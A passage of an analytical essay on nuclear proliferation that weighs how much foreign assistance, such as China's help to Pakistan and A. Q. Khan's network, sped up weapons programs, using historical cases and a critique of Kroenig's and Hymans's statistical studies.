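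The effect of China's help is harder to judge. Between 1981 and 1986, China gave Pakistan a weapon design, a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium and enrichment technology. Kroenig cites the view that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its implosion weapon without the Chinese design. Dennis thinks the blueprints and the uranium had "minimal effect" on Pakistan's speed, because its engineers still had to learn for themselves how to build the bomb the blueprints described. Neither estimates how long Pakistan would have taken without China's help.

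The dates seem to support Dennis. If China's 1982 gift was as large as the news reports he cites suggest, Pakistan had both a design and the material that year. Yet Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, eight years later.

But politics may have determined the 1990 date. From 1985, American law allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Pakistan therefore had a reason to make all the parts of a bomb without assembling them. It may have been able to build one years before 1990, in which case the eight-year gap overstates how much work remained after the gift.

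The claims by Kroenig and Dennis can both be true, because the design may have been hard to produce without being the bottleneck. Pakistan had ten years between its decision to build a weapon and China's gift of a design. That is far longer than the three physicists in Livermore's experiment needed to produce a workable design on paper, and Pakistan could probably have done the same. The Chinese design was still valuable because Pakistan did not test a weapon until 1998, and a design that had worked elsewhere gave it confidence that calculations alone could not.

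China's help with enrichment may have saved more time. Kroenig reports that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment facility was fully operational. Pakistan wanted an arsenal rather than two bombs, so it needed its own supply of uranium, and people who had already run such equipment could help with problems that Khan's plans did not explain. Dennis is probably right that the blueprints did little to bring the first bomb forward, but his argument does not cover the help with enrichment.

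### Why Libya failed and Iraq came closer

From 1987 to 2002, Pakistan and Khan supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. How much of this the Pakistani government approved is disputed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), David Albright, a physicist who has studied Khan's network closely, thinks senior officials gave some kind of support to the centrifuge transfers to North Korea but not to those to Libya or most of those to Iran. A smuggling network could ship parts and drawings, but it could hardly station hundreds of technicians in a customer's country, as the Soviet Union had done in China.

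Libya had oil money but little else that a weapons program needs. It bought centrifuge equipment and received a weapon design, and Khan apparently promised it a complete system for making weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used such a system. Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan leader, had already bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Khan later said that the Libyans and Iranians lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained people and technical knowledge. He had an interest in playing down the harm he had done, but independent research on Libya supports his claim.

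That research comes from Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who reconstructed the Libyan and Iraqi programs from archives and interviews. She found that almost every Libyan initiative stalled, mainly because the country could not find enough people to carry it out, according to a summary of her 2017 talk published by VCDNP, a Vienna research center on disarmament. Libyan officials still believed at one point that they were only five years from a bomb. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* explains that Gaddafi made the problem worse by dismantling state institutions to keep power for himself. Libya had few working organizations, and a nuclear program needs many of them to deliver their parts on time.

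American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan's network was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003, they tracked centrifuge parts from the factory onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and had the ship intercepted. Libya gave up its program that year. Montgomery adds that Gaddafi may have wanted the program partly to bargain with.

Libya received Khan's help for only about six years. China, Israel and Pakistan all took longer than that to build a bomb, so Libya's lack of one in 2003 does not prove that the help was useless. But after six years those countries had teams building or running plants, and Libya did not. A few more years would probably have made little difference unless Libya had also found engineers to do this work.

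Iraq received no bomb design or enrichment plant from another government, but it did get some foreign help. Kroenig lists Italian assistance with plutonium separation from 1976, and Albright told a Wilson Center audience that a German company, H+H Metalform, became a key supplier to Iraq's centrifuge project. The weapon as a whole can therefore fairly be called "largely unaided," although that description doesn't fit every part of the work.

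Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium. Over the next ten years it tried centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods without success before settling on electromagnetic separation. The Manhattan Project had used this method at Oak Ridge, in machines called calutrons. Dennis suggests foreign intelligence agencies misjudged the program because they did not expect a country to go back to 1940s technology. Calutrons produce material slowly, and he thinks Iraq could never have built a large arsenal with them, though it might have built a first bomb.

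A country without a supplier has to work out for itself which enrichment method to use and how to make it work, as Iraq's long search shows. A government that had run an enrichment plant could have told the Iraqis which methods to avoid and helped them with the one they chose. General information about what had worked was public, but Iraq still had trouble because it needed help making a method work in its own factories.

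Both Braut-Hegghammer and Albright think the 1991 Gulf War stopped a program that was making progress. She argues that Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait. This is speculative, and Iraq had management problems of its own because Saddam had split up the state to keep rivals from gaining power. But Iraq clearly came much closer to a weapon than Libya did. According to the New York Review of Books's review of Braut-Hegghammer's book, Iraq had both money and scientific resources, while Libya had only money.

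The comparison is uneven because Iraq worked on enrichment for about ten years and Libya had Khan's help for about six, but it still gives a good idea of how much a weapon design helps by itself. Libya had a design and Iraq did not, yet the design gave Libya no advantage because Libya had neither the material for a bomb nor the people to make one.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, nine years after Pakistan first helped it, by Kroenig's dating. That help did not produce the first bomb, because the centrifuges were for enriching uranium and the device used plutonium. Montgomery concludes that Khan's network did not noticeably speed up the first test, though it did help North Korea build a larger stockpile later.

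North Korea made better use of the technology than Khan's other customers, including Libya. It chose the better of two Pakistani centrifuge designs and learned to make the parts itself, probably by 2009. By then it had an active plutonium program, people who knew how to handle nuclear material, and a government that gave the bomb very high priority.

Experts disagree about whether the help saved Iran any time. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) thought it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without Khan's network. In *Ringing in Proliferation*, Montgomery (2005) concluded from a technical review that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to cut their development times significantly because they lacked tacit knowledge. In a later essay, he argued that the network as a whole slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Iran was left with a poor centrifuge, and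 its engineers knew this but could not test a machine based on a new design until 2009.

Khan's customers, including Iran, received mostly parts and plans. Nextgov reports that Kemp counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with very few people and resources, so it is hard to accept that Iran could not have done so alone. But without help, Iran might have spent years on other methods, as Iraq did, or chosen a machine that was too difficult. An early American study published by the National Security Archive concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

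Khan's customers were also easier to obstruct because their centrifuges shared many parts. Anyone who discovered one buyer's suppliers learned what to look for elsewhere. Governments used this knowledge to tighten export controls and to sabotage Iran's centrifuges, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus. These measures caused delays that would not have happened, or would have taken a different form, if each country had designed its own centrifuge.

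Iran eventually learned to enrich uranium on a large scale, but it had not built a weapon when airstrikes hit its nuclear sites in June 2025. Its history is poor evidence of how long it takes to build a bomb, because the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal held the program back for several years and Iran seems to have stopped short of a weapon partly by choice. Forecasts based only on its technical progress have been inaccurate. For example, Kroenig quoted a 2007 US intelligence estimate that Iran might be able to produce nuclear weapons as early as 2009.

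### What the countries that finished had in common

China, Israel and Pakistan all learned directly from people who had done the work. Soviet specialists lived in China, Israelis trained in France, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan. Libya had much less such contact. But France, the Soviet Union and China gave this help to governments that they considered useful allies and that could organize a large program, while Khan sold to those who would pay. It is therefore hard to tell whether Libya failed because it had too few foreign experts or would have failed even with more because it could not have used them.

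North Korea shows that foreign teachers are not essential at every stage, since it had its own experienced staff before Khan's centrifuges arrived. All the successful countries had a large group of people who could run and repair the equipment. Outside help could create such a group, but only in a country that could recruit and educate enough people, which China did in a few years and Libya could not do.

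Existing industry helped, but it did not have to be strong. China had weak industry in 1957 and faced Western restrictions on its imports, but it made up for this with Soviet equipment and a government willing to put scarce people and money into the bomb. Pakistan used a network of foreign suppliers to buy much of what it could not make, which worked but exposed the program to export controls. A country with better factories would have needed fewer foreign parts and been harder to stop.

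Losing foreign help did less damage than one might expect. France helped Israel for about six years, long enough to finish the main plants. China lost its supplier after less than three years of weapons help and still tested a bomb about four years later. Pakistan lost its French plutonium plant and moved to uranium. In each case, the damage depended on how much the country could continue alone when the help stopped. If the Soviets had withdrawn in 1958, before their specialists had trained China's engineers and started its plants, the damage would probably have been far greater.

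The effect of good management is harder to separate from that of political will. Braut-Hegghammer believes that Iraq and Libya failed mainly because neither leader made the bomb his top priority, and that the weak institutions these leaders had created then held the work back. Pakistan's program was also badly managed. Its plutonium and uranium groups competed, and almost nobody supervised Khan, which allowed him to sell the country's technology abroad. Pakistan still succeeded, about 18 years after deciding to build the bomb. Bad management probably delayed it by several years, but its government wanted the bomb enough to keep paying for the program until it worked.

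## Do the statistics show that nuclear assistance leads to the bomb?

Pakistan and Libya both received a bomb design and enrichment technology from abroad, but only Pakistan built a bomb. The two countries differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show how much the help mattered. Political scientists have therefore compared every country, year by year, to see whether those with foreign help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Importing the Bomb*, the main study of sensitive nuclear assistance, Kroenig found that they were.

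He is probably right that this kind of assistance raises the chance of getting a bomb. But his estimate depends heavily on three countries, and converting it into years saved requires guessing how likely each country was to succeed alone. It is also almost no use for measuring the value of information by itself, because every recipient in his data had help with a plant for producing fissile material.

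### How assistance could help

Kroenig describes four ways in which assistance could help a weapons program. A supplier can provide working designs for the recipient's engineers to copy. Its technicians can build and run a plant, which spares the recipient much of the trial and error. Importing technology can also cost less than developing it, since suppliers with a strategic reason to help have often charged little or nothing. For example, the Soviet Union "loaned" China the main parts for its enrichment and plutonium plants, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. Finally, a country that imports its plants gives other governments less time to stop it.

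The savings in money and the protection from foreign pressure come mostly from receiving finished equipment. A country that steals documents gets the designs but has to find the technicians, equipment and money itself.

### What Kroenig counted

The data cover every country from 1945 to 2000. Each row covers one country in one year, such as Brazil in 1980, and records whether the country acquired nuclear weapons that year. Kroenig dates acquisition to a country's first nuclear explosion or, if the country did not test right away, to the first weapon it assembled and could deliver. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in this period.

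The main variable records whether a country had ever received sensitive nuclear assistance, so a country that received it once counts as a recipient from then on. Reactors, scientific exchanges, uranium prospecting and missiles do not count as sensitive. Kroenig required at least two sources for each case. Three of the twelve recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000. North Korea did not test a device until 2006, so in these data it never acquired the bomb.

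Recipients were more industrialized than other countries and more likely to have a long-standing rival. In 75 percent of the country-years with assistance, the country was above Kroenig's threshold for industrial capacity, which means that it made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. In the country-years without assistance, the figure was 23 percent. The figures for having a long-standing rival were 76 percent with assistance and 27 percent without. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would therefore attribute some of the effects of industry and rivalry to assistance.

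To reduce this problem, Kroenig estimated the effect of assistance while controlling for industrial capacity, rivalry, income per person, alliances with nuclear-armed countries, level of democracy, and trade.

### How much likelier recipients were to get the bomb

Kroenig used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying when events happen. The hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year to a country that has not yet experienced it. The model has the form

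hazard = baseline hazard × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a variable, such as assistance or industrial capacity, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. The term exp(b) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power b. When a yes-or-no variable changes from no to yes, the hazard is exp(b) times as high, so exp(b) is called the hazard ratio. The baseline hazard can rise and fall over the years, but the ratio is assumed to stay the same.

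Across all 156 countries, the coefficient for assistance was 2.093. Since exp(2.093) is about 8.1, countries with assistance had a yearly risk of acquiring nuclear weapons about 8.1 times that of similar countries without it. Kroenig reports this as an increase of 711 percent.

Most of those 156 countries never tried to build a bomb, so Kroenig also analyzed the 18 that had weapons programs separately. The coefficient fell to 1.478, which gives a ratio of 4.38, or an increase of 338 percent. This figure is more useful for studying catch-up time, because that time begins when a country decides to build a bomb. The larger figure for all 156 may partly reflect which countries wanted a bomb.

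As a further check, Kroenig matched country-years with assistance to the most similar country-years without it. After matching, 75 percent of the assisted country-years and 73 percent of the unassisted ones were above the industrial threshold. He then ran the model on the matched sample alone and got a coefficient of 2.552, or a ratio of about 12.8.

The table shows all three results, with 95 percent ranges calculated from Kroenig's coefficients and standard errors. For the countries with weapons programs, for example, the coefficient is 1.478 and the standard error is 0.694, so the range is 1.478 ± 1.96 × 0.694, or 0.118 to 2.838. As a hazard ratio, that is about 1.1 to 17.

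| Comparison | Countries | Hazard ratio for assistance | 95 percent range | Hazard ratio for industrial capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 156 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 | 31 |
| Countries with weapons programs | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 | 26 |
| Matched sample | 48 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 | – |

Industrial capacity had a far larger effect than assistance, even among countries that were trying to build a bomb. This fits the history of Libya, which could buy equipment but had few people to run it. In the model, each point on a twenty-point democracy scale raises the risk by 12 percent. Compounded over the whole scale, that gives the most democratic countries about ten times the risk of the least democratic. Few experts would have predicted this, which is a reason to be cautious about the model's other results too.

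### How much depends on three countries

Kroenig tested his result by removing one country at a time. Assistance still had a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, whether he removed China, Israel or Pakistan. When he removed any two of the three, the effect was no longer significant. He finds this unsurprising, because it leaves only one country that received assistance and then built a bomb. That is a fair reply, and losing significance does not prove that the effect is zero. But the full data set of 5,901 country-years includes only three countries that built a bomb after receiving assistance.

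The full model also estimates nine coefficients from at most nine acquisitions. The method for calculating the 95 percent ranges works best with many more events, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the table shows. Even the range of 1.1 to 17 runs from a negligible effect to a very large one.

Counting each year separately makes the sample look larger than it is. A country that had no bomb in 1975 and none in 1976 does not provide two independent pieces of evidence. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, make this criticism of statistical work on nuclear weapons generally, and suggest that there may be too little data to model the spread of nuclear weapons with statistical certainty.

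They were responding to Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), which tested 31 variables that earlier studies had considered important. Bell found that only a minority of them explained past cases well and that even fewer helped to predict new ones. According to Solingen and Malnight, he also concluded that a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect. With so few cases, statistical tests can easily miss a real effect and can also make a false one look convincing.

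A simple count gives less support than the model does to the claim that assistance leads to the bomb. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller lists 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1954. Ten of them appear on Kroenig's list of recipients, and four of those ten got the bomb, counting North Korea. Of the other seven, France, India and South Africa got it. The success rates are 40 percent with assistance and 43 percent without. Adding the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which started earlier, raises the second rate to 60 percent.

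This count does not refute Kroenig, because it doesn't account for how long each country tried, when its help arrived or how much industry it had. If assistance allowed poorer countries to succeed as often as richer ones, it helped a great deal. But the count does suggest that, among countries that tried to build a bomb, the estimated benefit of assistance depends on timing and on how well the model adjusts for differences such as industry.

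The model may overstate the effect of assistance because it cannot fully adjust for how determined each country was to build a bomb. Kroenig has found elsewhere that governments are more likely to give sensitive assistance to countries that share an enemy with them. A country with a dangerous enemy also has more reason to finish its bomb, with or without help. His rivalry variable records whether a country had a long-standing rival, but not how dangerous the rival was or how much the government was willing to sacrifice.

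Unmeasured differences also cause a problem specific to hazard ratios. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, explain that these differences make it harder to compare any two groups over time. Suppose that two groups of countries start out equally capable and only one receives help. The most capable countries in that group soon build a bomb and drop out of the data, because the model follows only countries without one. The countries that remain are then less capable on average than those in the other group. This would make assistance look less useful than it was, so the errors do not all bias the estimate in the same direction.

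### Why a hazard ratio is not a number of years

A hazard ratio compares yearly chances, so a ratio of 4.38 does not mean that assistance makes a program about four times as fast. The time saved also depends on the yearly chance without assistance. Medical researchers face the same problem. According to *Treatment effect measures for culture conversion endpoints in phase IIb tuberculosis treatment*, a hazard ratio above 1 implies that patients respond faster but does not measure the reduction in time.

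We can convert the yearly chance of getting a bomb into a wait in years if we make the strong assumption that this chance stays constant. The median wait, by which half of a large group of countries would have a bomb, is then about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the yearly chance. The median wait with help is the median wait without help divided by the hazard ratio, a rule given in *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis*.

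Suppose a country without help has a 2 percent chance of getting the bomb each year. Its median wait is about 35 years, and a ratio of 4.38 cuts this to 8 years, saving 27. If the yearly chance is 20 percent, the median wait is only 3.5 years, and the same ratio cuts it to 0.8, saving less than 3 years. The table also shows the two ends of the 95 percent range.

| Yearly chance without help | Median wait without help (years) | With a ratio of 1.12 | With a ratio of 4.38 | With a ratio of 17 |
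|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 31 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 percent | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Kroenig's result for countries with weapons programs is therefore compatible with a saving of anything from a few months to more than 30 years.

The 2 percent row is close to the average for the 18 countries with weapons programs, which had at most nine acquisitions in 398 country-years, or about 2 percent a year. But that average includes many countries that gave up or never came close, so the median wait of 35 years mostly reflects how many programs failed, not how long a successful one took. The 20 percent row is closer to a country with strong industry and a determined government, such as the Soviet Union after 1945.

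Both rows assume a constant chance of finishing, but in a real program the chance is almost zero in the first years, while the country is building its plants, and rises later. Help could not have given the Soviet Union a bomb in ten months unless it included the fissile material. The example shows only that the same ratio can mean very different amounts of time saved.

A higher hazard may also mean either that assistance helped countries finish sooner or that it allowed some to finish that would otherwise have failed. Only the first is time saved in the ordinary sense, because a country that would never have succeeded alone has no unassisted finishing date to compare with.

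### What the data do not separate

Kroenig's variable treats very different kinds of help as the same. His list includes help with separating plutonium for all twelve recipients, and for Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Egypt and Algeria he lists nothing else. He records a weapon design for only three countries: Israel, Pakistan and Libya. Many people suspect that Pakistan also gave designs to Iran and North Korea, but he found no firm evidence. No country on the list received only a design, so these data cannot show how much a design helps by itself.

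The variable also does not measure how much help a country received. Egypt counts as a recipient because France gave it some assistance with plutonium in 1980. Yet in his discussion of individual countries, Kroenig uses Egypt as an example of a country that did not get the bomb because suppliers kept turning it down. Both can be true if the French help was minor, but then it should not have the same value in the data as the plant and reactor France built for Israel.

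Pakistan's dates pose a similar problem. It counts as a recipient from 1974, when France began to help with a plutonium plant that Pakistan never obtained in the form it wanted. China provided a bomb design and enriched uranium in the 1980s, but this didn't change the data because Pakistan was already counted as a recipient.

Espionage does not count as assistance, because the definition covers only help that another government chose to give. The Soviet Union therefore counts as an unassisted success, even though Fuchs gave it a description of the American bomb. Britain also counts as unassisted, although it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. If the documents and the experienced people shortened these programs, the unassisted group looks more successful than it should, and Kroenig's ratio is too low.

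Moving the Soviet Union into the assisted group would not solve the problem, because a single ratio would then cover both a country that received mainly documents and countries that received whole plants. Separating the effect of information from the effect of plants would require several countries that received only information, and the Soviet Union is the only clear case.

### Does civilian help also lead to weapons?

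Many more countries have received civilian nuclear help, such as research reactors, power plants and training. Researchers have studied whether this help makes a country more likely to start a weapons program, and whether it makes a program more likely to succeed. These questions are easy to confuse, but only the second is relevant to catch-up time.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. He concluded that civilian help makes countries more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially when they face a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. He argues that civilian projects create a group of experts and officials who can make a bomb seem achievable. If the government later decides to build one, it already has some of the people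 and technology it needs.

This is a plausible way for tacit knowledge to spread, and it fits South Africa, which sent the future heads of its laboratories to train in the United States. But cause and effect may also run the other way. Fuhrmann found in his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that countries already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology. Some may have signed agreements because they wanted a bomb, which would make the agreements partly a sign of a weapons program rather than its cause.

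In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), which Miller cites, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied whether technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, was linked to the start of weapons programs. Countries that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use, were more likely to pursue weapons. This does not show that the aid helped any of them finish a bomb.

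However, when Kroenig added a variable for foreign help with building a reactor, he found that countries with such help were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggests that some countries gave up the option of a bomb in exchange for civilian technology. The main agreement of this kind is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most of the world's countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2019) reports in *Supply to Deny* that after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers would help only countries that accepted such agreements. She argues that offers of nuclear technology persuaded countries to join the treaty and so gave them more to lose if they later built a bomb.

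Miller studied nuclear power plants specifically, and he too looked at both whether countries started weapons programs and whether they succeeded. In any given year, countries that were operating or building a power reactor had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons program, against 0.20 percent for other countries. But countries with power reactors tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller adjusted for this, their odds of starting a program were only 1.4 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. When he counted only operating reactors, countries that had them were slightly less likely to start a program than those that didn't (0.17 percent against 0.25 percent).

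Success rates were also similar. Of the nine countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they had a civilian power program, four got the bomb, compared with three of the eight that had no such program. An international group briefly worked on power reactors in North Korea in the early 2000s, and if this counts as a power program, the gap widens to five of ten versus two of seven. Miller acknowledges that countries start weapons programs too rarely for his tests to detect small effects. His results make it unlikely that power programs have a large effect on whether countries start weapons programs, but they are much less informative about success, for which he had only 17 countries.

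Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Agreements that provide training or research reactors could therefore make weapons more likely even if power plants do not.

Miller's explanation is that a power program helps with the technical work but creates political obstacles. It gives foreign intelligence services something to watch, and it makes a country depend on imported fuel and equipment that suppliers can cut off. In the 1970s, the United States blocked or restricted sales of enrichment and plutonium technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which had justified the purchases as part of a civilian power program. Iraq attracted less attention because it had no power program. In 1983, the CIA identified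 no weapons program there and thought that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to be able to build a bomb by the 1990s, but Iraq was already trying to enrich uranium instead.

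## Did programs that received help finish sooner?

Kroenig estimated yearly chances of getting the bomb, which are hard to turn into years saved. Counting how long each program took is more direct. The political scientist Jacques Hymans did this in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) for the 17 countries that he thinks seriously tried to build a bomb. His measure, which is nearly the same as catch-up time, runs from the government's decision to the first successful test or, if the country did not test, to its first usable weapon.

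By his count, programs that received sensitive assistance took about three times as long as those that did not. This is poor evidence that help slows a program, because the two groups of countries were so different. But some scholars argue, with some evidence, that help can delay a badly run program.

### How long each program took

All seven programs that started before 1970 produced a bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, taking about 17 years on average. Most experts had expected the opposite, because the science had become public and the technology had spread. In 2009, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had both worked in the American nuclear program, wrote that a well-industrialized country with enough talent, money and determination could build a bomb in less than three years, though no country has ever done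 it that fast.

The table gives Hymans's figure for each successful program and the results of using other dates. The third column uses Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance.

| Country | Start | Sensitive assistance | Years, by Hymans's count | Years on other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | No | 3 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | No | 4 | 7 from Stalin's order of 1942 |
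| Britain | 1946 | No | 6 | 5 from 1947 |
| France | 1954 | No | 6 | 5 from 1955 |
| China | 1955 | Yes | 9 | – |
| Israel | 1958 | Yes | 15 | 9 to a probable weapon in 1967 |
| India | 1964 | No | 10 | 2 from 1972; 26 to a weapon it could deliver |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Yes | 18 | 11 to weapons-grade uranium; 26 to its first tests |
| South Africa | 1974 | No | 5 | 8 from 1971 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Yes | 29 | 13 to a US estimate that it probably had a bomb; 26 to its first test |

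The seven early programs took an average of 7.6 years, and the three later ones an average of 17.3. North Korea accounts for much of the slowdown. Without it, the later average would be 11.5 years, based on only two countries, and one of them, South Africa, was faster than Britain or France.

The drop in the success rate is harder to dismiss as chance. If success had nothing to do with the starting date, every way of choosing the ten successes from the 17 programs would be equally likely. Only 120 of the 19,448 possible choices include all seven early programs, so the chance of this result would be about 0.6 percent.

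However, the list may make the early programs look better than they were. Hymans leaves out Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland because scholars generally think these countries only explored the idea of a bomb. They make these judgments partly in hindsight, and a program that produced nothing is easier to dismiss as not serious. Hymans thinks this happened to Yugoslavia. The data set he started from classed its program as exploratory, although President Tito had ordered a bomb in 1974. If Germany, Sweden and Switzerland counted as serious attempts, the early success rate would be seven out of ten.

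### Programs with help took longer

The four countries that received sensitive assistance took an average of almost 18 years (9, 15, 18 and 29). The other six took an average of less than 6 years (3, 4, 6, 6, 10 and 5), about 12 years less.

The gap remains when programs are grouped by start date, so the late starts of Pakistan and North Korea don't fully explain it. Among the programs that began before 1970, China and Israel averaged 12 years and the other five averaged about 6. Among the later ones, Pakistan and North Korea averaged 23.5 years, while South Africa took 5.

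A more likely reason is that countries ask for help when they can't easily do the work themselves. Kroenig's recipients were more industrialized than the average country, but here they are compared with other countries that built a bomb, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Comparing China with India is fairer, since both were large and poor. China received Soviet equipment and instructors and took nine years. India received a Canadian research reactor but no sensitive assistance, and took ten. These times don't suggest that help slowed China down, but the one-year difference isn't a reliable measure of the time help saved, because India stopped work on its explosive for part of that period.

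The averages also count years before any help arrived. North Korea's program was 17 years old when Pakistan began to help it in 1997. China's program was three years old when it first received sensitive assistance, Pakistan's was two and Israel's was one, according to Kroenig's dates. Together, these years make up 23 of the four countries' 71, and help can't have sped up or slowed down the programs during them. A slow program also has more time to find a supplier, so slow programs are more likely to end up in the assisted group.

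Comparing only programs that finished can also bias the result in either direction. Suppose help allows a weak country to build a bomb after 18 years, when it would otherwise have given up. That adds a slow program to the assisted average, while a similar country that gives up without help is left out. South Korea abandoned its program after eight years and Yugoslavia after 13, and neither counts toward the unassisted average. Help that rescued failing programs could therefore make assisted countries look slower. Excluding unfinished programs can also make assisted countries look faster, because it leaves out Libya, which received help but did not finish in 33 years.

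Finally, some of the "unassisted" countries had a great deal of help. The Soviet Union had stolen documents, and Britain had scientists from Los Alamos. Counting both as assisted changes the averages to 13.5 years with help and 6 without, which cuts the gap from 12 years to 7.5.

### How much depends on the dates

Choosing different dates can change the length of a single program by more than ten years. Hymans gives Israel's program 15 years, which implies a first weapon in about 1973. If Israel had one by 1967, as Kroenig thinks, the program took only nine years.

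Much of the disagreement is about what counts as having the bomb. In the early 1990s, American intelligence began to treat North Korea as armed because it seemed to have enough plutonium. In November 1993 it estimated a better than even chance that the country already had one or two weapons. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, argues that North Korea's first test, in 2006, showed that this standard was wrong. The explosion probably released less energy than 1,000 tons of TNT. Hymans considers the test a failure and measures the length of North Korea's program up to its second test, in 2009.

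Hymans is right that having the material is different from having a weapon, but a test doesn't always show that a country has a weapon either. India's 1974 test was also weak, perhaps equal to 2,000 to 4,000 tons of TNT, and Indian scientists thought they would need another one before they could make weapons. Hymans still ends India's ten years with that test, noting that India was seeking a "peaceful" explosive at the time.

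India's starting date is just as uncertain. According to *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a study of how Western intelligence judged the Indian and Argentine programs, India began its first explosives project in 1964 and shut it down the same year. It formally restarted work on a device in 1972 and probably could not deliver a weapon until about 1990.

Pakistan decided to build nuclear weapons in 1972. According to Koch (2014), *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, it had weapons-grade uranium in 1983 (11 years after the decision), had a bomb that aircraft could carry in 1986 (14 years) and carried out its first tests in 1998 (26 years).

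Using the dates in the table that most favor assistance, the helped countries took an average of 10.5 years and the others 9.3. Using the dates that least favor it, the averages are 19.8 years and 4. Both calculations mix standards in a way that no real study should, but they show that the helped countries took longer on average whichever dates we choose from the table, by anywhere from about 1 year to about 16.

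### Did political leaders get in the way?

Hymans rejects several common explanations for the slowdown. He rules out inexperience because most of the later countries had run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb, while the first three nuclear powers had started from nothing. He also doesn't think the cause was a lack of money, because Iraq spent about a billion dollars, and the countries that succeeded were on average poorer when they started than those that failed. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because income per person is a poor measure of what a country can make, as Libya's oil wealth showed.

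His own explanation is bad management. Scientists work efficiently, he argues, when they have ample resources, control their own work and feel committed to the project, usually out of national pride. Strong state institutions deter leaders from overruling experts on technical questions. Many of the later programs were in what political scientists call neopatrimonial states, where power belongs to a ruler and his circle more than to offices with fixed rules. Such a ruler can easily interfere, and the more he wants the bomb, the more likely he is to do so.

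China built a bomb in nine years even though Mao's government was neopatrimonial. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and valued expertise above political loyalty. Nie's team finished three years ahead of its original target, before Mao began the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against supposed enemies within the party and state. That campaign sent leading scientists to work on farms and badly disrupted China's nuclear submarine project. Hymans thinks that if Nie's team had only kept to its original schedule, the campaign would probably have delayed the bomb by a decade.

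Other scholars accept that management matters but doubt that it explains so much. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Gaurav Kampani reviewed the book in a debate, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union under Stalin was also neopatrimonial, yet its program was the second fastest in history. The United States had the fastest program, even though Britain, France, South Africa and Israel all score higher on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Fuhrmann thinks the war explains much of the American speed.

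Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies, which exceptional people or circumstances can overcome. This is reasonable but makes his theory hard to test, because he can then credit any fast program in a badly governed country to a talented manager. India also makes the theory hard to test, because Hymans classes it as a country with strong institutions, while Fuhrmann notes that it scores about the same as Yugoslavia on the index. Israel had strong institutions and French help, but by Hymans's count it still took 15 years.

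The index correlates fairly strongly with how efficient the programs were. The book gave the correlation as 0.77, but Hymans later corrected it to −0.57. He calls the measure very crude and puts little weight on it.

Kampani objects to Hymans's use of Iraq as a main example of interference. From 1981 to 1987, Saddam Hussein mostly left his nuclear scientists alone, and they still made little progress. Kampani blames their own leader, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who restricted contact between groups and insisted on his own version of a part instead of using a proven design. The heavy interference began only in 1987, when Saddam's son-in-law took over. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and had weak industry. It did build missiles and chemical weapons under the same ruler, which is difficult to explain if the type of government was the main problem.

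Kampani seems right that freedom for scientists is not enough. A leader who knows no physics also needs a way to tell good technical advice from bad. Secrecy makes this harder because it keeps outside experts from reviewing the work.

### Can help slow a program down?

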